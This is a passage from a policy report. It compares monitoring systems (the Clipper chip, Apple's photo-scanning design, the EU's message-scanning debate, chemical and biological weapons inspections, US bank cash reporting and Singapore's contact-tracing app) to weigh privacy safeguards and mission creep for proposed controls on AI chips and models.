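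In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a flaw that let users keep the Clipper chip's encryption while locking the police out. The flaw did more harm to the police than to the phones' owners, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes it as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. Later opponents can fairly cite it as a case where the government repeatedly called a design secure and was wrong. Few outsiders had been able to check the design, because the NSA kept the encryption method secret until 1998.

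The criminals whom the police most wanted to listen to had good reason to avoid the Clipper chip, and they had alternatives. Foreign companies could sell encryption with no American access built in, and anyone could copy PGP, a free encryption program released in 1991.

Hardly anyone bought the Clipper chip. According to the Center, only one commercial phone ever contained it. The Justice Department was the only significant buyer. Distrust probably explains part of the weak demand, but few people were buying expensive encrypted phones of any kind.

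Clipper had so many other problems that its failure doesn't show the privacy objection alone would have defeated it. After it failed, the police could still investigate by seizing devices, questioning witnesses and sometimes asking a court to compel decryption.

#### Is chip tracking another Clipper?

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses Clipper as a warning against building controls into AI chips, and argues that the mere existence of government backdoors undermined users' confidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has pointed out that the comparison is weak on content. It adds that Clipper was a classified programme with a secret algorithm, whereas the Chip Security Act provides for unclassified reports to Congress. This openness helps if outsiders can also examine the tracking software.

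AI chips are also harder to replace than encryption software. Someone who disliked Clipper in 1994 could copy PGP in minutes, but a company that dislikes American AI chips has to find another manufacturer with enough advanced chips to sell. That makes tracking more likely to work than Clipper was, and harder to refuse. Clipper was also voluntary, so people could defeat it by not buying it, while the Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for exported chips.

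A closer modern match for Clipper would be the power that Plan A's critic feared, which could let governments read what people type to AI systems. DNA screening is less similar to Clipper, since the company reads the order anyway.

### Matching photos without seeing them

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes a system meant to find known abuse images in iCloud Photos, the company's online photo storage, without letting Apple see customers' other pictures. Other companies look for abuse images on their own servers, where they can open every file.

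Before uploading a photo, the phone would calculate a fingerprint of it called a NeuralHash. This was meant to stay the same when somebody cropped or resized the picture or turned it black and white, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Apple would store an encrypted list of the fingerprints of known abuse images on every phone, and the phone would compare the photo's fingerprint with that list. The comparison was blinded, which hid the result from both the phone and its owner.

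The phone would upload each photo with a "safety voucher", an encrypted package containing the match result and a low-resolution copy. Apple wouldn't have the key to open the vouchers. Each matching photo would supply one share of that key, using the same kind of secret sharing as SecureDNA, and Apple would need about 30 shares to reconstruct it. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes this threshold as the unusual feature of the cryptography. Phones would also send some fake vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches of anyone below the threshold.

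Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could open only the vouchers for the matching photos. According to Educated Guesswork, a security blog, Apple would then run a second, independent fingerprint test to catch harmless pictures doctored to match. Next, an employee would look at the low-resolution copies. If they showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that supplied the fingerprints.

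#### One account in a trillion

Apple claimed its photo-scanning system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. With a billion users, that would mean about one mistake in a thousand years.

The arithmetic behind the claim is sound, given its assumptions. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) reports that NeuralHash produced three false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary photos and none on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate. At that rate, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 10⁻³³. An account would need nearly 6 million photos before the chance reached one in a trillion.

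Errors may not be independent, though. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters*, an analysis from a Canadian non-profit, points out that outsiders knew nothing about the test photos and that NeuralHash may not treat all kinds of image alike. Someone who takes thousands of similar pictures might have many that produce false matches for the same reason. Even so, 30 accidental matches would be very unlikely, and an employee would look at them before Apple reported anyone. These safeguards against false alarms were much better than any yet proposed for AI data centres.

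### Who controls the list

The academic paper *Crypto in Context* notes that few people questioned the soundness of Apple's security proofs. Most critics were worried about something the proofs didn't cover.

The best-known criticism is *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), by prominent cryptographers and security researchers. They examine "client-side scanning", meaning any system that searches for targeted material on the user's own device. They accept that little or no information would leave the device unless the software found a match, but conclude that such scanning still "creates serious security and privacy risks for all society".

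They argue partly that a phone's owner can't check what the software is looking for. Apple's list would have been a set of encrypted numbers, and a number derived from a photo of a protest looks like any other. The matching also works the same way for any picture, so a government that wanted to find people with a banned cartoon would only have to get the cartoon's number added to the list. Before 2021 Apple could answer such a demand by saying that it had no means of searching people's phones. With the scanner installed, it would have had to refuse even though it was able to comply.

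The threshold would have given some protection here, because one banned cartoon can't produce 30 matches. A government would have had to add a whole collection, such as the pictures that members of an opposition movement send each other. But Apple set the threshold and said it might change it. If the error rate in use had been as low as in the test, a threshold of six or seven would still have kept the promise of one in a trillion for a library of a million photos.

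#### Apple's defence

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that "multiple levels of auditability" would protect the system from governments, according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021). The threat model review describes these levels. It also explains that American law lets only one private organisation, the National Center, possess abuse images, so Apple could neither make the list nor inspect how the Center made it. Apple assumed that harmless pictures might get onto the list, by mistake or because somebody had coerced the people in charge.

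Apple's main protection against governments adding other images was to use only fingerprints that at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, had supplied independently. If one government had added the fingerprint of a cartoon, Apple would have discarded it because the other country's list wouldn't have contained it. This would have stopped a government acting alone, but not two allied governments that wanted the same addition. Apple would also have missed real abuse images that only one organisation knew about.

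Apple also planned to put the same list on every iPhone worldwide and publish a hash of it, which users could compare with the hash on their own phones. An auditor could have confirmed that Apple had added nothing to what the organisations supplied. These checks would have shown that nobody had targeted a particular user and that the entries came from those organisations. They wouldn't have shown what the pictures were, because that requires looking at them.

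The remaining safeguard was the Apple employee who would look at the matches. If the matches were 30 political cartoons, the employee would report nothing. This review would guard against mistakes, and against a government that could influence the list but not Apple. It would do much less against a government that could give Apple orders, because a law requiring Apple to search for cartoons could also require it to report them.

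#### Why Apple gave up

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, saying that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. At the same time, it announced that customers could choose to encrypt their stored photos so that Apple itself couldn't read them. In a fuller explanation to a child-safety group in August 2023, Apple wrote that scanning everyone's private files would create new weaknesses for thieves to exploit, and that searching for one kind of content would make bulk surveillance possible and invite demands to search encrypted messages.

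Apple had come to accept the argument it had tried to answer two years earlier, although the cryptography hadn't changed. This is good evidence that a well-informed company, with every reason to defend its design, came to doubt that it could refuse government demands to add to it. It isn't evidence that governments would have made those demands, because Apple never switched the system on. The company also had a reputation for privacy to protect, and customers had reacted badly.

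Victims of abuse have argued that the decision harms them, and a group of them sued Apple for failing to look for the images in iCloud. Chawake (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple* that a federal judge dismissed the case in July 2026 because of a 1996 law that shields companies from liability for what their users store. The judge said that it was up to lawmakers to protect children, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). Douglas (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* that a separate suit by West Virginia is continuing in a state court.

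### Scanning messages in the European Union

European lawmakers have been arguing about similar scanning since 2022, when the European Commission proposed making online services detect abuse material. The proposal, which opponents call "Chat Control", included messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read. A company can check such messages only on the sender's device before encryption or on the recipient's device after decryption.

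The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped compulsory scanning of all messages from its position in November 2025, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Since then, the argument has mainly been about voluntary scanning, in which a company chooses to check its users' messages. A temporary law allows this until April 2028 but exempts encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal (*EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, Euronews, 2026).

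The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent, so companies could choose to scan everyone who uses their services. The European Parliament wants compulsory searches instead, but only of specific suspects and only with a judge's permission, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exempt encrypted messages from scanning. But in a paper leaked on December 1, Ireland, which is leading the talks for the Council, proposes removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The German Bar Association warns that this could allow scanning on people's phones. The two sides had not agreed by December 5, and the next round of talks is due on December 8.

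They also disagree about what companies may look for. At least nine governments want to allow searches for known images, new images and grooming (an adult's approaches to a child for sexual abuse), while the Parliament would allow only known images, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The choice greatly affects the number of false alarms. At the rate Apple measured, checking a billion photos against a list of known images would produce about 30 false matches. A program that tried to recognise new abuse images would flag 10 million if it were wrong about 1% of harmless photos. It would also have no list to audit, so nobody could say in advance exactly which pictures it would flag.

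By December 1, 594 researchers had signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. They warned that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose millions of people's data, and that even list-matching is less accurate and secure than its developers first claimed (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026). They support searching the messages of suspects whom a judge has identified. On the other side, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, told the Irish government that children would be at risk unless negotiators agreed "without delay" (O'Keeffe, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, 2026).

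The Parliament's answer to the surveillance objection is to have a judge decide whom to search, one case at a time, which doesn't depend on cryptography. Companies would therefore miss offenders whom nobody yet suspects, and finding those people is the main appeal of scanning everyone.

### How the list problem applies to DNA and chips

Cryptography can let monitors see only the material that matches a list, but it can't determine what should be on the list or stop people with legal power over it from changing it. Other monitoring schemes have the same problem, to very different degrees.

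| Scheme | Who decides what to look for | Can the people checked find out what it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo scanning | Child-safety organisations in at least two countries, with Apple | No |
| SecureDNA | The keepers of the hazard list | Mostly, since most hazards are public |
| Location checks on AI chips | The American government | Yes, since export rules are public |
| Secret tests of AI models | The inspectors | No |

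SecureDNA's design is the closest to Apple's, since both compare blinded fingerprints with a hidden list. But biologists can examine most entries on a DNA list and debate whether they are dangerous, whereas the law forbids almost everyone to look at the images behind Apple's list. In the version of SecureDNA that its designers tested, customers whose orders were refused could also see which hazard had matched, while Apple's customers would have learned of a match only when they lost their accounts. The objection to Apple's list therefore applies fully only to the entries that SecureDNA keeps secret, and the simplest answer is to keep few entries secret.

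Benchtop DNA synthesizers also resemble Apple's plan in that the check happens on equipment the customer owns. But these customers are laboratories, and the information at risk is usually a trade secret.

Location checks don't use a hidden list. Apple's critics might still say that once tracking software is on every exported chip, a government will only need to ask for one more function. That is a fair worry, but adding a function would be a much bigger change than adding to Apple's list. Apple's scanner could have searched for political pictures if someone had added some numbers that nobody could read. A program that signs and returns a random number would need new code with access to the chip's work before it could search for anything, and customers who could read the code would have a good chance of noticing.

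Of the AI proposals, the secret tests that inspectors might run on a company's model most resemble Apple's list, because the company couldn't check what the inspectors were looking for. Apple's rule that two countries must agree on every entry might work better for these tests than it would have for photos. Allied governments might well want to search for the same pictures, but the United States and China would have little reason to help each other steal a model.

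## Inspecting chemical and biological facilities

Rival governments have let international inspectors into their chemical plants since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The treaty bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. In 2001, talks on a similar inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, an older treaty against germ weapons, collapsed after the United States rejected the draft. In both cases, companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets, and governments had the same fear about military secrets.

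### Declarations and routine visits

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, according to how useful they are for weapons and for ordinary industry. The first list includes sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use, and the third includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use to make plastics. Governments must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a third-list chemical a year, and inspectors may visit those that make more than 200 tonnes. The limits for the first two lists are much lower.

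The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does the inspections. Most are routine visits to check that a plant is doing what its government declared. The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection under Ahmet Üzümcü, its head from 2010 to 2018, according to its announcement in Diplomat Magazine. The treaty has 193 members, and by 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*.

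Governments can also leave things out of their declarations. In April, OPCW (2026) reported new evidence that Syria's former government had concealed the extent of its chemical weapons programme. OPCW teams visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026, but only after that government had fallen and its successor had agreed to help.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

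The treaty's answer to hidden sites is the challenge inspection. Any member that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to inspect a site, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. To discourage frivolous requests, three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can vote within 12 hours to stop one. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the part of the treaty with the detailed rules, gives this timetable for an undeclared site:

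| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country | The OPCW tells the host government which site they will inspect |
| 12 hours after they arrive | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary |
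| 108 hours | The inspectors get inside |

While they wait, the inspectors can take air and soil samples around the boundary and check lorries leaving the site. They are not allowed to search people or private cars.

Inspectors negotiate what they can see inside a facility through a process called managed access. Suppose they suspect a pesticide factory of making nerve agents, which are chemically related to some pesticides, and the factory also has a valuable secret process. The managers first brief the inspectors and point out anything they consider sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan of the areas they want to enter, and the two sides bargain over it.

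Facility managers can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit sample tests to checking for listed chemicals or the substances these break down into. They can have inspectors pick some of the buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, they can let only one inspector into a room.

In return, the host government has to make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. The managers might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they think acceptable and may not keep irrelevant material. A government may take account of its constitution's limits on searches, but may not use them to conceal a violation.

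The restricted sample test protects privacy much as Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog does. It shows whether the factory has handled a nerve agent without revealing how it makes its pesticide. Inspecting randomly chosen buildings gives weaker evidence. If one of 20 buildings contains a forbidden production line, inspectors who pick five have a 25% chance of finding it, and they would need to enter 18 for a 90% chance. Random sampling works much better for detecting large AI training runs, because they would leave traces on thousands of chips.

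Nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real challenge inspection. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) called such a request "uncharted territory", even though a chemical attack had killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018. No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since. Thousands of routine inspections show that companies can tolerate visits to declared plants, but they are weaker evidence of how a hostile search of a secret site would go.

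### How the treaty got through the Senate

The American Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One condition requires American officials to get a warrant if the owner of a site refuses entry. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, and a challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Another condition forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. In 1998 Congress gave the president the power to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999) sets out the rules on samples, records and inspections that the government proposed more than two years after the treaty came into force.

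The warrants address much of the objection about private property, though they cause some delay. The president's power to refuse is harder to defend, because it conflicts with the treaty's central promise that no member can turn away a challenge inspection. Other governments could claim the same power, including those the United States would most like to inspect.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade group, had advised on the inspection rules during the negotiations and urged the Senate to approve the treaty. American chemical companies also stood to lose customers if the Senate voted no, because from 2000 the treaty would bar participating countries from trading second-list chemicals with countries that hadn't joined.

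### The draft for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972 and has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The Soviet Union ran an enormous germ weapons programme while it was a member. After that programme and Iraq's came to light, governments began negotiating a protocol to the convention in 1995. The chairman, Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text in March 2001.

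Under Tóth's text, governments would have declared some of their biological facilities, including parts of their biodefence programmes and sites working with listed germs. International staff would have visited some of the declared facilities, chosen at random. Members could also have requested investigations of suspicious sites, alleged attacks and unusual disease outbreaks.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text on July 25, 2001. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001) prints his full statement, in which he first argued that the inspections wouldn't work however intrusive they were. He also cited the risk to American commercial interests and national security, which the Washington Post's *U.S. kills germ warfare pact* (2001) gave as the reason for the rejection.

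According to Mahley, the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and the list kept changing. Governments would declare an almost random selection, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 200 and receives five visits a year. An honest declared site could expect a visit about once in 40 years, while a secret weapons laboratory among the other 9,800 would never get one unless another government asked for an investigation. Mahley also expected most visits to be in the countries least likely to be cheating.

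Mahley also argued that inspections could expose secrets. The size of a plant can reveal how much of a drug its owner expects to sell, and the layout of ordinary equipment can show what makes production efficient. Even a company that used every protection in the draft couldn't be sure what an inspector had worked out. Using those protections might also look suspicious, and a competitor or hostile government could exploit that suspicion by making false accusations. He added that the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country describing one at the talks, and so had the most to lose.

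The American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine and random visits but was willing to accept investigations of serious suspicions with strong safeguards. A biological sample can be worth more to a thief than a chemical one, because a thief who takes a few living cells of a company's production strain may be able to grow more, while one who takes a little of a chemical still has to work out how to make it.

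#### What trial visits and Iraq showed

Several governments, including those of Britain, Brazil, Canada and the Netherlands, tested inspection methods at vaccine plants and other biological sites during the 1990s. They generally reported that inspectors could find out what a site was for while its managers protected commercial secrets. These trials are useful evidence against the industry's fears, but they don't answer Mahley's main argument, because the hosts had volunteered and none of them was hiding a weapons programme.

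The evidence from Iraq is more mixed. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had the right to go anywhere in the country. They visited Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made animal feed, but Iraq did not admit to producing germ weapons until July 1995. The strongest evidence against it was import records showing that it had bought far more growth medium (the food that bacteria grow in) than its hospitals could use. Mahley had a point, since four years of very intrusive visits had not been enough by themselves, but he was wrong to suggest that inspectors could never get useful information. They succeeded by combining visits with what this report calls usage data, under powers that no government would accept voluntarily.

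#### The reply from the draft's defenders

Supporters of the protocol argued that it didn't need to catch every violator, because declarations, visits and investigations would together make a government less confident that it could keep a weapons programme secret. Two weeks before the rejection, the former negotiator James Leonard testified at the same House hearing as Mahley (2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). Leonard accepted that the draft had clear imperfections but said that completing it would make America safer. Pearson, Dando and Sims point out in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that, just before the rejection, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries involved had called for the text to be the basis of a final agreement.

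Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed anyway. He was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, so he had an interest in spreading the blame, but he supports his account with the other delegations' own proposals. Russia wanted to define permitted quantities of germs, which could have made small weapons programmes legal. Russia and China opposed investigating suspicious outbreaks. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment. Pakistan also wanted the right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security, which closely resembled the power over chemical inspections that Congress had given the American president in 1998.

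Ward and the defenders can both be right, because a country can accept a text as the basis for a deal without accepting its terms. Ward makes a good case that a strong protocol was unlikely, but he can't show that the holdouts would have refused every compromise, because the American rejection ended the talks first. Whitehair and Brugger describe the collapse in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

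### Attempts since 2001

The talks needed every government's consent, so one refusal was enough to stop them. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), by an observer who has covered the meetings for two decades, argues that without this rule the other governments could have carried on. They didn't return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to consider ways of strengthening the convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists "possible legally-binding measures" as part of the group's mandate.

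The working group also decides by consensus. In December 2024, Russia blocked a plan for a special conference that would have adopted two smaller reforms, on scientific advice and international assistance, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The group also missed its target of finishing in 2025. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text of a report, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

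Inspections are further off than that figure suggests. The section on verification would mainly create another group to discuss the subject. In August, delegates were still working out what the group should discuss, such as prohibited activities, quantities of germs and equipment, according to a UN transcript. American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that export controls were still among the most disputed issues. This supports Ward's view that the trouble in 2001 went well beyond one government.

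The group's last scheduled session opened on December 7, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Any recommendations will go to a conference of the members in 2027.

### Why the two treaties ended differently

The best-supported explanation is that forbidden chemical work is easier to recognise than forbidden biological work. Mahley said that the main ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so the relatively few plants that make them need distinctive equipment, and an undeclared plant is suspicious. Ward says that a few kilograms of a germ could sicken or kill thousands of people, and that equipment filling a single room could produce it. A government wouldn't need a stockpile, because it could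 take over a lawful factory and grow the germs within days. The rule against searching private cars would also matter more in biological inspections, since a starter culture fits in a pocket. By the same reasoning, a large AI training run would be easier to recognise than a run on a few chips, just as a chemical weapons plant is easier to recognise than a germ laboratory.

People on both sides of the argument accepted this difference. Ward reports that the Clinton administration, which supported negotiating a protocol, shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but thought that more openness would deter cheating. So the difference explains why people expected less from biological inspections, but not why the United States decided that the smaller benefit wasn't worth having.

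The industries' positions also fit the outcomes, but it is less clear that they caused them. Chemical companies helped write their treaty and stood to lose trade if America stayed out, while drug companies had no such incentive. Mahley discussed commercial secrets at length, which suggests the companies' worries mattered. But in Ward's account, the struggle inside the American government was over how closely to copy the chemical treaty, and drug companies played no part in it. Their opposition probably made the protocol easier to reject, but there isn't enough evidence to say their support would have saved it.

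Military secrets seem to have mattered more. Six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small germ factory made from commercially available parts, both for defensive research. Inspectors who learned of such projects might have accused the United States of breaking the convention. The factory also supports Mahley's first argument, because its builders wanted to see whether anyone would notice the purchases.

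Chemical companies and armed forces also had valuable secrets, so the value of the secrets can't be the whole explanation. A chemical inspector can often resolve a suspicion by testing for a listed substance, without seeing the rest of the plant. In biology, a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may use the same germ, and telling them apart may require looking at the research itself.

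## Whether monitoring spreads beyond its purpose

Once a privacy-preserving design has limited what monitors see, the strongest objection is that monitoring may spread beyond its original purpose. International inspectors work under treaties that many governments would have to agree to change. A national government can often extend its own monitoring with a new regulation, and sometimes the monitoring expands without any government action. American bank reporting provides more than 50 years of evidence on this. COVID-19 contact-tracing apps are also a useful case because governments chose different designs and police then wanted the data.

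### A threshold that nobody moved

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to help investigators follow criminals' money. Under a 1972 Treasury rule, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, with details such as the customer's name, address and taxpayer number. The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculates in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that adjusting it would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023.

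In 1972 money, $10,000 in 2023 was worth about $1,370. Prices rose by about 4% a year on average, which halves the real value of a fixed threshold every 18 years. Even 2% inflation would halve it every 35 years. Inflation therefore extended reporting to much smaller transactions without the Treasury having to propose or defend the change, as it would have had to do for a $1,370 threshold in 1972. A fixed limit on AI training has the same weakness as computing gets cheaper.

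Banks and other businesses filed 20.9 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year, up from 12.9 million in 2002. GAO found that a $20,000 threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65%, to about 7.3 million, and an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut it by at least 90%, to about 2.1 million or fewer. The number of reports has also changed for reasons other than inflation, as software has become better at adding up a customer's transactions and card payments have replaced some cash.

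Officials also widened the system deliberately. They extended the duty to more kinds of business, including casinos, and in 1987 the Treasury told banks to add together a customer's cash transactions over a day. One large bank told GAO that it now records people's details for transactions of $500 or more, in case later ones take the day's total past $10,000. The electronic form that became compulsory in 2013 has a gender field. Filers complete it on 77% of forms, although about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use it.

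### Reports of suspicion

In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require a second kind of report, on transactions that a bank finds suspicious. The bank may not tell the customer that it has filed one. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury bureau that collects both kinds, gives these totals:

| Fiscal year | Suspicious activity reports | Cash reports |
|---|---|---|
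| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

Banks have good reason to report when in doubt, because an unnecessary report costs them little, while failing to file a required one can lead to a large penalty. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in 2025.

Banks also file suspicious activity reports on customers who seem to be splitting up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 threshold, which is a crime. Banks reported this more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023, and some of the customers may simply have disliked giving their details. According to *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), testimony from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the system, the most common reasons for filing are that the bank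 was unsure where money came from and that a transaction fell below the threshold. Only 0.013% of the reports concern terrorism.

#### How many reports anyone uses

Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's main portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The figure is rough because the portal doesn't count reports that investigators read only in summary, and investigators can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them.

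Unopened reports still have some effect, because investigators search the whole collection. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in 2025, and each search can scan millions of innocent people's records to find one suspect's. In GAO's survey, 91% of agencies called cash reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. But about 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

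The reports help existing investigations more than they start new ones. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, searched the data in 94% of their cases in 2025, but only 11.7% of their new investigations began with a report. The Cato testimony puts that number at 275, which is small beside 26 million reports a year, though the count leaves out other agencies. The FBI linked reports to 39% of its active investigations of complex financial crime and 15% of those on international terrorism.

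About 76% of agencies told GAO that a higher threshold would harm their work. Agencies don't pay for the reports, so they have little reason to give any up, but GAO's data partly support them. In 2023, agencies opened 3.4% of reports on sums above $50,000 and 2.2% of those on smaller sums, so a threshold of $72,880 would remove many reports that investigators now open. Exempting more low-risk businesses might do less harm, since agencies opened only 1.5% of reports involving petrol stations.

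Estimates of the cost vary widely. FinCEN's figures imply about $3.40 per cash report, while some banks told GAO they spend between $10 and $81. At those rates, 21.5 million reports would cost between $73 million and $1.7 billion. The Cato Institute (2026) cites $59 billion a year, but that figure comes from a survey by a company that sells compliance services, and it covers far more than filling in cash reports.

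### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Treasury lowered the threshold for reporting cash transactions to $200 for some businesses near the Mexican border, such as those that cash cheques or send money abroad. It raised the figure to $1,000 after public criticism and a lawsuit, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Blankenship (2026) reports in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that in September some businesses in Texas and New Mexico had to report transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. The Treasury needed no new law to do this because it already had the power to set lower thresholds for particular areas.

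President Trump then extended the system to immigration. In his executive order of May 19, 2026, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, he told the Treasury to warn banks about customers who aren't allowed to work in the United States. He also asked for rules that would let banks seek information on "whether account holders possess lawful immigration status" when other warning signs justified it.

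In June FinCEN (2026) asked banks to watch for payroll fraud and identity theft connected with unauthorised workers, and to mark their reports with a code so investigators could find them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations, was already one of the five heaviest users of cash reports on FinCEN's portal.

Part of this is ordinary tax enforcement, and in 2023 FinCEN issued a notice about payroll fraud in the building trade. A rule proposed in November would confirm that banks may ask for more information about the owners of companies, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). It would not require them to check anyone's immigration status. Still, a customer who years ago gave her bank a tax number instead of a Social Security number may now attract extra scrutiny for it. The Act's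 purposes include criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, which are broad enough to allow many new uses.

The same government reduced other monitoring. In August FinCEN permanently exempted American businesses from having to disclose their true owners (Sanneh, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, 2026). In November it and the Federal Reserve dropped a six-year-old plan to require records of some cross-border transfers of $250 or more, leaving the threshold at $3,000 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026).

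The Treasury is also considering higher thresholds for both main kinds of report, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A Senate bill introduced in October 2025 would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, but congress.wiki records no progress on it since then.

So monitoring can shrink as well as grow. In these two years it shrank for business owners, who are well organised and had complained loudly, and grew for immigrants and people using cash near the border. Anyone judging a proposed system should therefore ask whether the people it would cover first, and those it might cover later, could resist it.

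### Contact tracing and the police

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. The app exchanged encrypted identifiers between nearby phones by Bluetooth, and the Ministry of Health held the key that linked those identifiers to people. In June 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, said the data was "purely for contact-tracing. Period", according to the newsletter We, The Citizens.

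On January 4, 2021, another minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (Tan, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). This required no new law, because Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already let police obtain any data and no exemption had been made for TraceTogether. Four days later, in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, the government admitted that it had been wrong not to disclose this.

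In February, Parliament restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, explains that these limits override any other law. Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The law also required agencies to delete the data after the pandemic.

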